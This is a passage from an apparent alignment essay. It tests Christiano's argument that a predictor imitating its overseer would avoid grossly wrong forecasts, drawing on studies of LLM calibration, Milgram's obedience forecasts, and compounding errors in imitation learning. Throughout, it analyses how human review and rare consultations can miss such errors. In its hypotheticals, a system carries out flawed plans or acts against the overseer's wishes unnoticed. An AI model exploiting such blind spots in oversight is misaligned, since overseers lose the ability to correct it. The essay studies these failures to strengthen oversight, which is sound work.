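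The reply works for some of Yudkowsky's examples. People have written a great deal about refusing blackmailers and ignoring absurd threats. A predictor that has learned from this writing will predict that the overseer will refuse the mugger, even if its own calculations would have favoured paying. The brain simulation is a harder case for the reply, because the novelists and philosophers who have written about such minds disagree, and the overseer may never have said whom she agrees with.

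Digital twins are models set up to answer as particular people would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that they can reproduce the average effects seen in behavioural experiments but provide little information about which individuals differ from the average. Newer models and richer information about each person improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher needs. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used survey panel members' earlier answers to predict their later ones. The models did better on questions with two or a few possible answers than on subjective questions or ones that tend to divide people.

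Human writing seems to help most where people agree. That may be enough for Christiano, whose strong claim is about predictions that almost anyone would find absurd. Human writing is not much help when the overseer has unusual values or the question is new to everyone. The predictor also has to apply what it learned from that writing to the case at hand. A model trained on every book about simulated minds could still approve the deletion if its only inputs were a file size and a date.

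### Whether models' doubts fall in the right places

Asking when uncertain works only if the predictor is less confident when it is wrong, and off-the-shelf language models often aren't. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models judge whether passages answered search queries, and compared the verdicts with human assessors' verdicts. When the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, their average confidence was over 95% whether they were right or wrong. The researchers also asked the models which of two passages was better, then asked again with the order swapped. The models contradicted themselves on roughly a quarter to almost half of the pairs. In about three quarters of those contradictions, they were more than 95% confident both times.

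*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that the stated confidence of models used as judges is much higher than their accuracy warrants. More accurate models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger models agreed with people more often on moral dilemmas, but that high agreement did not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

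Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with real behaviour in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They gave models between 3 and 71 of a user's past reactions to comments on a Luxembourgish news site, and asked them to predict whether the user would like or dislike the next comment. An off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters was right 54% of the time. A formula that only counted the user's past likes did better, at 59%. The model's average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting errors.

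The researchers then trained the same model on about 57,000 reactions from other users. Its accuracy rose to 76%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.20 to below 0.01. This favours Christiano, because the model was trained on people's real answers, which the rare consultations also provide. But its average confidence was 0.66 when it was wrong and 0.78 when it was right, so low confidence was still only a weak warning of error. The test users were new to the model, but their reactions came from the same site and period as the training data. Schwager and colleagues did not test new kinds of cases, and they call reliable confidence on such cases, over several turns of interaction, the central open challenge.

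In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, now an old model, to make digital twins of 88 crowd workers from their demographic details and their answers to three surveys. Each twin was then given 43 further questions on a seven-point scale. It answered for the worker if its confidence was above 75% and otherwise left the question to the worker. The twins answered 51% of the questions and were off by 0.97 points on average. Their guesses on the other questions would have been off by 1.47 points.

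The twins tended to ask about the right questions, but they were too confident on the questions they answered, averaging 88.8%. If that confidence had been calibrated, they would have missed the exact answer on only 11.2% of those questions. Even if every miss had been by the full six points of the scale, the average error would have been no more than 0.67 points.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) strengthens this idea with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a language model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. To estimate the model's confidence, the method shows it examples of several annotators' preferences, one annotator at a time, and averages the resulting probabilities. The designers then use cases with known human answers to look for a confidence threshold above which the model agrees with people at a chosen rate. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model. The guarantee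 applies only to new cases from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

The method also assumes that agreement with people rises with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues found that this isn't always true when GPT-4 is the judge (*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, 2026). They trained a separate model to rank the judge's verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them, and it met the chosen rate of agreement more often. Its theoretical guarantee again assumes that cases come from a fixed source.

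In some tasks, a model's confidence is a very good guide to whether people would agree with its judgement. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and a model judged which of two stories was closer to a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the model chose 5, as it did for most pairs, it agreed with confident people between 95% and 97% of the time. When it chose 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance, so a system would have been right to ask a person about those pairs. But agreement with confident people was also no better than chance when the model chose 4. People found those pairs easy, and a rating of 4 out of 5 gives little warning that the model may be wrong.

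The results are worse when the judge has too little evidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied a judge that accepts its own verdict when it is confident and passes the case to a stronger model when it isn't. On prose without a reference answer, every language model tested as a judge performed near chance and stayed confident. Passing such a case to a stronger model helps little if that model is also guessing confidently.

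*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a recent model, on choosing a court's holding (its ruling on a point of law) from a list. When the list contained no correct option, the model should have declined to choose, but in 60% of those items it chose one anyway, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. The test measures whether a model can tell that none of the usual answers fits, although it doesn't involve predicting a person. The researchers found that ignoring any answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 could prevent many of the wrong choices. They needed examples with known answers to find a suitable threshold, and designers won't have such examples for a kind of case that nobody has foreseen.

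Image recognition has produced a case similar to the barrels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared how people and four models chose between two categories for images generated to target each model. Even on images that every participant put in the same category, the models agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement was no better when participants said they were certain. Because the images were made to target the models, the results show that such cases exist, but not how often they would occur by chance.

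## Which mispredictions of people other people notice

The person in Yudkowsky's story notices the wrong prediction because she can look into the tenth barrel. An overseer who reads a forecast of her own verdict can check it similarly, by deciding what she would say and comparing. Other people who might catch the error, such as an auditor reading the logs, can't do this because they don't know what the overseer would have said. A system that carries out plans also has to predict what people besides its overseer would do, for example whether a night guard would stop a machine that was about to hurt someone. The overseer has no direct way to know what the guard would do either.

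People who don't know the outcome can only compare the machine's forecast with their own. If the two are far apart, the machine's forecast looks absurd to them, though their own may be the wrong one. They won't notice the machine's error if their own forecast is wrong in the same way.

### Simulation and theory

Simulation theory, defended by the philosopher Alvin Goldman among others, is one of the two main accounts of how people predict each other. It holds that people use their own minds as models of other minds. Someone who wonders whether a friend will take a job imagines getting the offer herself, sees what she would decide, and expects the same of the friend. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) compared this to finding out where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide by sending a miniature tube down a scale model, which works even for someone who knows no physics.

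According to the rival account, people apply a learned theory of how minds work, made up of generalisations such as "people don't hurt strangers without a reason". A theory like this can be wrong in a consistent direction. Many people who work out the waterslide problem in their heads expect the tube to keep curving after it leaves the slide, and almost nobody expects it to curve the other way. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) called the two accounts "the only games in town" and treated them as mutually exclusive, so that evidence against one supports the other.

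The accounts differ on which errors a judge will miss. If she simulates, she will object to a forecast when she can't imagine doing what it predicts. She will miss errors about people who differ from her and about situations she can't recreate in her imagination. Psychologists call the first weakness the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others would make the same choice as oneself. The second is the hot–cold empathy gap, the difficulty a calm person has in predicting what someone frightened, hungry or in pain will do.

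If someone judges forecasts by a theory of human behaviour, she will object when a forecast contradicts it. She will miss any wrong forecast that fits the theory, and so will everyone else who has learned it. She will also object to some correct forecasts, because people sometimes do what the theory rules out.

### The argument from error

People's errors about each other often fall on one side of the true answer. Saxe used this pattern to argue against the theory that people predict others by simulating them. Someone who made predictions with a scale model of a slide might start the tube slightly differently each time, but her errors would fall evenly around the true answer.

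In an experiment by Ruffman with four-year-olds, a child and an adult sit in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. A bead goes from the first dish into a bag, hidden from view, and only the child knows that it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say "red". A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who couldn't set aside her own knowledge would say "green". Answering "red" makes sense if the children believe that people who don't know something get it wrong.

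Adults generally overestimate how logically other people reason, but they can also be too cynical about them. In a study by Kruger and Gilovich, husbands and wives predicted that their spouses would claim a lot of responsibility for the good events in the marriage and little for the bad ones. But the spouses tended to claim about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones. Students who had never met the couples predicted an even stronger bias.

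Simulation theorists usually reply that the simulation works properly but starts from the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this for the "curse of knowledge", where people assume that others know what they themselves know. She objects that this reply doesn't explain why the inputs should be wrong in these particular ways.

*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* responds to several of her examples, from both adults and children, on simulation's behalf. Simulation can easily account for the errors about people under pressure. People who imagine a stressful scene leave out some of the stress and hardly ever add too much, so their errors nearly all go in the same direction even though they are simulating. It is harder to see how leaving something out of the imagined scene would lead a child to say "red".

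Nichols and Stich had suggested that people simulate others where they predict accurately and do something else where they don't. Saxe disagreed, because a theory of mind can also predict accurately: its short cuts survive because they usually give the right answer. She preferred a mixture, in which the theory sets up the simulation and constrains it. If she is right, a judge's good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence that the judge will recognise an error in an unusual one.

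### The forecasts for Milgram's experiment

The most famous example of a forecast that looked sensible but was badly wrong comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience research. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported how 40 men from the New Haven area behaved in what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher". The "learner", an accountant trained for the part, sat in the next room. The teacher had orders to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing it by 15 volts each time. The 30 switches went up to 450 volts, two switches past those labelled "Danger: Severe Shock".

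The learner received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then made no more sound. Whenever a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter went through four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Milgram gave 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology a detailed description of the experiment and asked how far 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would go. Their estimates of the number who would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3. Milgram's colleagues generally thought that few people, if any, would pass the "Very Strong Shock" range, which ends at 240 volts. In the experiment, nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 participants reached 450 volts.

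In *The Perils of Obedience*, a later magazine article, Milgram wrote that before the experiments he had also asked psychiatrists, other students, academics and middle-class adults to predict the results. The psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts and only 4% to reach 300. They assumed that the learner would demand his release at 150 volts. In the 1963 report he never speaks, so the fair comparison is with a version in which he protests aloud.

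| Forecasters | Forecast for 450 volts | Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 psychology students | 1.2% (average) | Learner pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Psychiatrists | About 0.1% | Learner protests aloud | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

If one machine had predicted that 1% of people would go to the end and another had predicted 65%, these forecasters would have accepted the first prediction and rejected the second as obviously and badly wrong.

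Observing real behaviour would have corrected them almost at once. If 1.2% of people go to the end, the chance that two people picked at random both do so is about one in 7,000 (0.012²). If 65% do, five sessions will include at least two such people about 95% of the time. Five sessions would therefore have been better evidence than the opinions of any number of thoughtful readers. Christiano's rare consultations provide this kind of evidence about the overseer's own answers, as long as the situation comes up in one of them, but they provide none about the night guard.

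Milgram allowed that the students were remote from the situation and that a description may not convey what it was like. This is consistent with the students simulating the situation but leaving out the pressure. But people who watched through one-way mirrors knew the details and could see the participants sweat and tremble, and they also underestimated how far the participants would go.

In another version of the experiment, Milgram let the teachers choose the shocks themselves. The average was below 60 volts, and 38 out of 40 never went past 150, so a forecast of restraint would have been about right. People generally don't hurt strangers without a reason, but the forecasters seem to have underestimated how good a reason the experimenter's orders would appear to be. People make this mistake about themselves as well. When Milgram asked 110 people how far they would go, all of them expected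 to stop at some point. An overseer's account of what she would do in an emergency may be no more reliable.

The direction of the error matters for Christiano's argument, where the danger is that the system wrongly predicts its overseer would approve. A predictor with the same beliefs as Milgram's students makes the opposite error, expecting people to refuse when they would obey. If it is predicting its overseer, this mostly makes the system too cautious. The error is more dangerous when the system's plan relies on a guard or a technician to refuse a harmful order, because nothing stops the harm if that person obeys. Anyone who reviewed the plan beforehand would have found the assumption reasonable.

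### Why more judges may not help

Milgram's experiment is famous partly because its results surprised people, so it is weak evidence of how well they forecast each other in general. They can do much better. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts, as well as PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample, to forecast how well 15 ways of motivating people, some with money and some without, would work in a task that took real effort. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

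As a group, the experts did better than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments from least to most effective. The experts' academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with their accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope could use non-experts' effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to identify some who outperformed the experts on other forecasts. Anyone choosing a person to vet a machine's predictions of people should therefore check that person's past forecasts before their qualifications.

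Averaging forecasts helps when people's errors differ. Let each forecaster's error be *b* + *e*, where *b* is the part everyone shares and *e* is the forecaster's own, with mean zero and variance σ². If the individual parts are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*, so adding forecasters shrinks only the second term.

In the motivation experiments, *b* must have been small. Milgram's 14 students all gave answers within three percentage points of each other, but their average was about 64 points too low, so nearly all of their error was shared. Asking a thousand more students like them would hardly have reduced that error, and the students' close agreement would have looked like a reason to trust them.

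Experts can also share a mistake about when people differ. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts how well experimental findings would hold up under various changes. The findings were the same across demographic groups, but the experts had expected more variation. Assuming that nothing would change predicted the stability of the results very well, while the experts' forecasts were not very informative. Many of the experts would have doubted a machine that correctly predicted no difference between groups.

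### Models that predict too much rationality

A reviewer is most likely to miss a model's errors if people make the same ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found evidence of this overlap. They tested five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on choices between gambles.

Many people would choose a certain $50 over a 60% chance of $100, even though the gamble has the higher expected value (0.6 × $100 = $60), because people tend to avoid risk when the chance of a gain is moderate or large. The researchers used 9,831 problems like this from an existing dataset, in which at least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. They asked the models to predict what a participant would choose, either directly or after reasoning step by step. They then compared the predictions with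 people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the option with the highest expected value.

| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's real choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, after reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, after reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
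| Llama-3-70B, after reasoning | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting people's choices, its predictions followed the rule almost perfectly, while real people followed it only loosely. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

Reasoning also made the predictions more extreme. The researchers tested four of the models with and without reasoning on the full dataset. For three of them, reasoning increased the average squared error even though it improved the correlation with people's choices, probably because a model gave the same answer every time after reasoning, while people split. If 60% of people take a gamble and the model always predicts that they will, it is right about the majority but overstates their share by 40 points.

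This mistake can be the kind that worries Christiano. A system that manages an overseer's savings might predict that she would approve a risky investment because its expected return is higher, when she would have kept the money safe. An auditor would probably find the forecast sensible, because choosing the higher expected return looks like good judgement.

Liu and colleagues also tested the similarity to human thinking with a task that runs in the opposite direction, from a choice to the preference behind it. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than giving up one. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that treats the chooser as nearly rational. GPT-4o's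 rankings, after reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's.

In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings were somewhat further from the rational model's. GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational model's (0.74 at best), so GPT-4o had picked up some of the ways in which people's inferences depart from the rational ones. A reader will tend to find GPT-4o's explanation of someone's behaviour natural, because it is close to the one she would have given.

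Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict other people's choices between gambles, so a direct comparison with the models is missing. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people correctly predict whether others will lean towards risk or away from it, but underestimate how strongly. People therefore seem to err in the same direction as the models, but the models' errors may be much larger. A reviewer would have little reason to object to a single forecast, but might start to question the forecasts after seeing several hundred in which nobody chose the safe option.

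Liu and colleagues suspect that the models learned the mistake from their training data. Editors remove slips and bad logic from books and articles before publication, so these texts show people at their most reasonable. On the theory account, models could also have learned the mistake from the generalisations people write down about each other in novels, advice columns and business books. On the simulation account, people and models should have less in common, because a model has no human mind to put in the other person's place.

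### Human-looking choices in newer models

Later papers report more mixed results, but they measure what models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence of what they would predict about people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models still choose the option with the highest expected gain unless instructed otherwise. Their choices could also shift in roughly the direction that an emotion such as fear shifts people's, but only when the researchers induced the emotion. A predictor that works the same way would account for an overseer's fear only if it had information that the overseer was afraid.

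*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. In choices between lotteries, language models, like people, give too much weight to rare events when they read the probabilities and too little when they learn them from experience. The paper attributes part of this to models mistakenly treating what people do as a guide to what they prefer. So models aren't always too rational, and the direction of their errors seems to depend on the task and the instructions.

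A model's choices may also resemble people's even when it makes them in a different way. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models' overall choices resembled people's in tasks where the chooser learns from repeated outcomes. The models resembled people overall because they strongly tended to follow the most recent outcomes, but they behaved very differently from people when the researchers looked at what had just happened before each choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also concludes that models and people decide in different ways, and that agreement between their choices is not enough to show a shared mechanism. A reviewer who sees only the overall choices would have no reason to complain. If conditions change, those may diverge too, so the reviewer's earlier approval is weak evidence that the model will keep matching people.

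### Foreign errors and shared errors

Christiano's main example is a forecast that an overseer will order her own death. A judge who predicts people by imagining herself in their place would notice the error because she can't imagine giving the order, and one who relies on a theory of how people behave would notice it because it contradicts nearly every generalisation she has. Errors foreign to human thinking are the ones human reviewers are good at catching, and Christiano's argument is strongest for them.

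Reviewers miss a machine's errors when they share them, and more information about the case may not help. In the barrel story, anyone who looks inside can see that the machine is wrong. But Milgram's observers watched his subjects through one-way mirrors and still expected them to obey less than they did.

Christiano could answer that people have always made these mistakes about each other without destroying the world, so a machine that made only errors that people also make would be about as safe as a human deputy. That is a fair point about a single deputy, but thousands of copies of one predictor would all make the same mistake at once, and fewer people would be around to be surprised by the result.

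As a predictor improves, reviewers also catch a smaller share of its errors if training removes foreign errors faster than shared ones. In an invented example, a predictor makes 100 serious errors, 80 foreign and 20 shared. Reviewers who read all its forecasts catch 90% of the foreign errors and 10% of the shared ones, or 74 in total. A better predictor, trained on more human writing, makes only 8 foreign errors but the same 20 shared ones, and the reviewers catch about 9 of the 28. The new predictor is safer, since about 19 errors get through instead of 26, but it will look far safer than it is to someone who counts only the errors that reviewers report.

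Reviewers can't read every forecast, so they have to guess which ones need checking. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes a survey by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan of how people judge where a model will fail. Participants saw whether a person or a language model had answered a question correctly, then guessed whether the same person or model would get a related question right. The survey covered 79 kinds of task and produced nearly 19,000 examples. Participants guessed quite well about other people but much worse about models, because models' abilities aren't correlated in the way people's are.

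The researchers suggested that experience with models might improve these guesses. Until it does, overseers will probably check a predictor as they would a new colleague, by concentrating on the difficult cases. But a machine that can forecast how a hostile negotiation will end might still need testing on easy questions that a human colleague wouldn't, such as whether the boss would like to stay alive.

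## Errors too small or too rare to show in one prediction

A reviewer who checks forecasts one at a time can find only the errors that show in a single forecast. Yudkowsky also worried about series of forecasts that are each sensible but together end in catastrophe. Both of his examples count against Christiano's strong claim, because the individual forecasts in them don't look obviously and badly wrong.

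### Ten checks

Suppose a genie must show its overseer every plan ten times, from ten different angles, before acting. One plan has a fatal flaw, and the overseer has a 60% chance (an invented figure) of missing it at each check. If her misses are independent, the probability that she misses the flaw all ten times is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the checks nearly always stop the plan.

A designer now converts the genie into a pseudo-genie with a perfectly calibrated predictor, which gives "no objection" a probability of 60% at each of ten checks. If the pseudo-genie always acts on the most likely response, it predicts "no objection" ten times and carries out the plan. It will do the same with every plan of this kind, even though each prediction is the best single guess. If it instead samples each prediction independently, it makes this mistake only 0.6% of the time, as often as the real overseer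 does.

Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely because he expected a person's misses to be correlated. Suppose one flaw in five is of a kind the overseer never sees, and she has a 50% chance of missing any other flaw at each check. Her average miss rate per check is still 60%, but about 20% of flaws now get past all ten checks. Given ten flawed plans, the real genie would carry out at least one of them about 89% of the time. The strong claim doesn't cover jobs in which the real genie fails too, so the example is much weaker. It still has some force because the modal pseudo-genie carries out every flawed plan, while the real genie carries out only one in five.

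### A remark that has to come once

The other example worried him more. In it, a person would say something important in at least one of 100 rounds of commands, and its absence from all 100 would be catastrophic. Suppose the job is to reorganise a company's records and the remark is "check that the backups still work". The overseer makes this remark exactly once per job, in an unpredictable round, so she has a 1% chance of making it in any given round. The modal prediction for every round is therefore that she won't make it, and a pseudo-genie that acts on modal predictions never checks the backups.

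Sampling helps less here than it did with the ten checks. If the predictor samples the remark with a 1% probability in each round, independently of the other rounds, the probability that the remark never appears in 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, whereas the real overseer always makes it at least once.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the chance can't stay at 1%. If she speaks in exactly one of the 100 rounds, each equally likely, and has said nothing before round *k*, the chance that she speaks in round *k* is 1/(101 − *k*).

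| Round | Chance of the remark, if she has not made it yet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 51 | 2% |
| 91 | 10% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 100 | 100% |

By round 100 the remark is certain, so a forecast of silence is a gross error and the strong claim survives.

One of Yudkowsky's two answers to this was that a system with partial coverage might well make such an error. It could forecast her reaction to each command very well without keeping track of what she hasn't yet said, and it would hardly learn to keep track from the rare consultations. If the system consults her on 0.001% of decisions, only about one 100-round job in two million contains two consultations, so the data contain almost no evidence of how her answer in one round depends on another.

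His other answer was that there may be no final round. Suppose the overseer has a 1% chance of speaking up in every round, however long she has been silent, and the job runs for a million rounds. Silence is then the best guess in every round, and no single prediction of it is a large error. Over the whole job, the real overseer would speak up about 10,000 times, but the modal pseudo-genie never would. Yudkowsky imagined a gradual slide into catastrophe over those million rounds.

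Sampling does better in this endless job because the predictor also speaks up about 10,000 times. But if it can't tell which rounds would prompt her, it makes nearly all of its remarks in the wrong rounds, like the sampled refusals among the thousand purchases. Timing matters a great deal for objections to particular orders, though hardly at all for a reminder about backups, which is useful at almost any time.

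### How many consultations it takes

Suppose an overseer objects to 1% of some kind of decision, and the predictor gives an objection zero probability. A single objection would refute that prediction. The chance that *n* random consultations contain no objection is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes 299 consultations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the system consults her on 0.001% of decisions, it makes about 30 million decisions in the time it takes to consult her 299 times. At a million decisions a day, that takes a month, during which the system goes against her wishes about 300,000 times.

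For rare objections, the number of consultations is close to three divided by the probability of an objection.

| Share of decisions she objects to | Consultations for a 95% chance of seeing one | Decisions made meanwhile | Time at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 million | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3 billion | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 300 billion | 820 years |

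A month may be an acceptable wait if the errors are small and someone can correct them afterwards. If a single error could be catastrophic, even the wait in the top row is far too long. These figures are for cases chosen at random, and someone who searches for rare errors may find them much sooner.

### Measuring a wrong probability

A good predictor seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives an objection a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%. A single objection would not refute that prediction, as it would a prediction of zero, so an auditor has to weigh the evidence for each figure.

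An objection is ten times as likely if the true figure is 1%, which counts as ln 10, or 2.303 nats, in favour of 1%. A consultation without an objection is slightly more likely if the true figure is 0.1% (99.9% against 99%), and so counts as ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.009 nats, the other way. If she really objects 1% of the time, the average evidence per consultation is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.009 ≈ 0.014 nats.

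Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For true probabilities *P* and predicted probabilities *Q*, the general formula is

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *x*. It is the average extra surprise of someone who relies on the predictor instead of the true probabilities, and it is zero only when the two agree.

An auditor who starts with even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1 against the predictor needs about 3 nats of evidence (ln 20), which takes 213 consultations on average. That many consultations would contain about two objections on average, but about 12% of the time they contain none, and the evidence then favours the predictor's wrong figure by nearly 7 to 1. At the 0.001% rate, collecting 213 consultations takes about 21 million decisions.

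The divergence depends on the two probabilities themselves as well as the gap between them. The predictor above is off by 0.9 percentage points. If it gave an objection a 50% chance when the true figure was 50.9%, the gap would be the same, but reaching 20 to 1 would take about 18,500 consultations. Errors this small are practically impossible to notice, and a job with enough rounds can contain many of them.

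These errors are easier to see in complete jobs, because the divergence for a whole job is the sum of the average divergences in its rounds, given what came before each one. For example, if consultations show the overseer only the current command, no number of them will expose the predictor that gives the backup remark 1% in every round, since 1% is the right figure for a round picked at random. In a complete job, the divergence is about 1 nat (99 × ln(1/0.99)), so three complete jobs would give odds of almost 20 to 1 against the predictor, from 300 answers. The designer could get complete jobs by tossing the coin once per job instead of once per round. The average workload would stay the same, but the overseer would have to sit through the whole job when the coin landed heads.

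Sending her the record of earlier rounds, which a designer might do anyway to make up for her missing memories, would also help. If she can see from the record that a modal pseudo-genie has never mentioned the backups, her chance of mentioning them in a randomly chosen round rises from 1% to about 5%. A 95% chance of catching the omission then requires 57 consultations instead of 299. She would have to spend time reading the record, which may cover up to 99 earlier rounds.

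### When forecasts change the next situation

In practice, unlike in these examples, a wrong forecast usually affects the questions that follow, because the system acts on it. A program that imitates a good driver and steers slightly too far left soon faces a view of the road that the good driver never saw, so it has no example of how to get back.

Imitation learning is the study of programs that copy an expert's actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that these programs' errors can compound, so that the bound on the harm grows with the square of the job's length. Suppose a program has an error rate of ε in the situations the expert reaches, and the job has *T* steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the program would make ε*T* errors on average, but the bound allows for as many as ε*T*².

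At an error rate of 0.1%, an imitator would make an average of 0.1 errors over 100 steps if its mistakes didn't compound. If they do, the upper bound is 10. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the imitator lost for the rest of the job. The chance of making that mistake is about 0.1% at each step, and an average of about 50 steps remain afterwards, so the expected number of wrong steps is about 5, half the bound. For a job of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 errors, so it doesn't rule out the imitator getting every step wrong, even though its error rate in the expert's own situations is still 0.1%.

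Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that comes close to this worst case. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If its error rate is 0.1% when it is given the correct previous item, their formula gives about 4.7 errors in 100 items when it has to use its own previous output instead.

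Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), has the imitator do the job itself while the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The designers add her answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat. The bound falls to *u*ε*T*, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own situations and *u* is the most harm one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the harm grows only in proportion to the job's length. If she can't, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the method doesn't improve the worst-case bound.

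Christiano's consultations provide corrective data of this kind, because the coin selects situations that the pseudo-genie has reached by acting on its own forecasts. This is an advantage over a predictor trained only on records of the overseer at work. But Ross and colleagues ask the expert about every step of a practice run, and even then, with finite data, their basic guarantee needs a number of runs that grows with the square of the job's length. Christiano's scheme gets one answer per 100,000 decisions, so corrections arrive far more slowly. The condition on *u* also fails for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records.

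### What later theory changed

Quadratic growth at first seemed unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can do better, even if it can query the expert as it learns.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found assumptions under which the growth disappears. They trained the imitator to maximise the probability it gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so a model that learns from complete records is penalised for leaving out the backup remark. The number of demonstrations the imitator needs doesn't depend on the job's length if the same rule governs every step, the imitator's set of possible models includes the expert, and the total reward at stake in a job stays fixed. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer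 runs.

This supports Christiano's argument, but people don't fit the assumptions very well. Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic growth can remain when the expert acts partly at random and rewards accumulate at every step. Any trainable set of models is also unlikely to include an exact copy of a particular human overseer.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out what happens when the set of models doesn't include the expert. They measured error as the squared distance between the real and predicted distributions of whole sequences. Even if the best model in the set has a very small error, ordinary training can pick one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. For example, if the best possible error is 0.001, the trained model's error could be around 0.1 for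 sequences of 100 steps. Methods that avoid this exist in theory but are computationally impractical, and no method that adds up errors step by step can avoid it. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that a model's inability to represent the expert matters more for this growth than a shortage of data.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that sees an expert's actions with occasional random errors and must perform as well as the expert would without them. An overseer who sometimes clicks "approve" by accident poses the same problem. If the learner has only recordings, the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the job. For a 100-step job with errors in 10% of steps, the formula for this growth multiplies the requirement by tens of thousands. If the learner can ask the expert about the situations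 it reaches itself, the requirement grows only with about the square of the job's length, even though the expert's answers contain the same kind of errors.

In robot control, errors can grow faster than quadratically. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that they can double with each step in the worst case, and that predicting the expert's actions from earlier states reduces this compounding.

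### Simulated people in long conversations

A pseudo-genie works largely by having one part of a machine ask questions and another answer them as the overseer would. Researchers have found that when language models play a person for many turns, the portrayal often fades.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four language models that hadn't seen the instructions rated the latest segment for signs of ADHD on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

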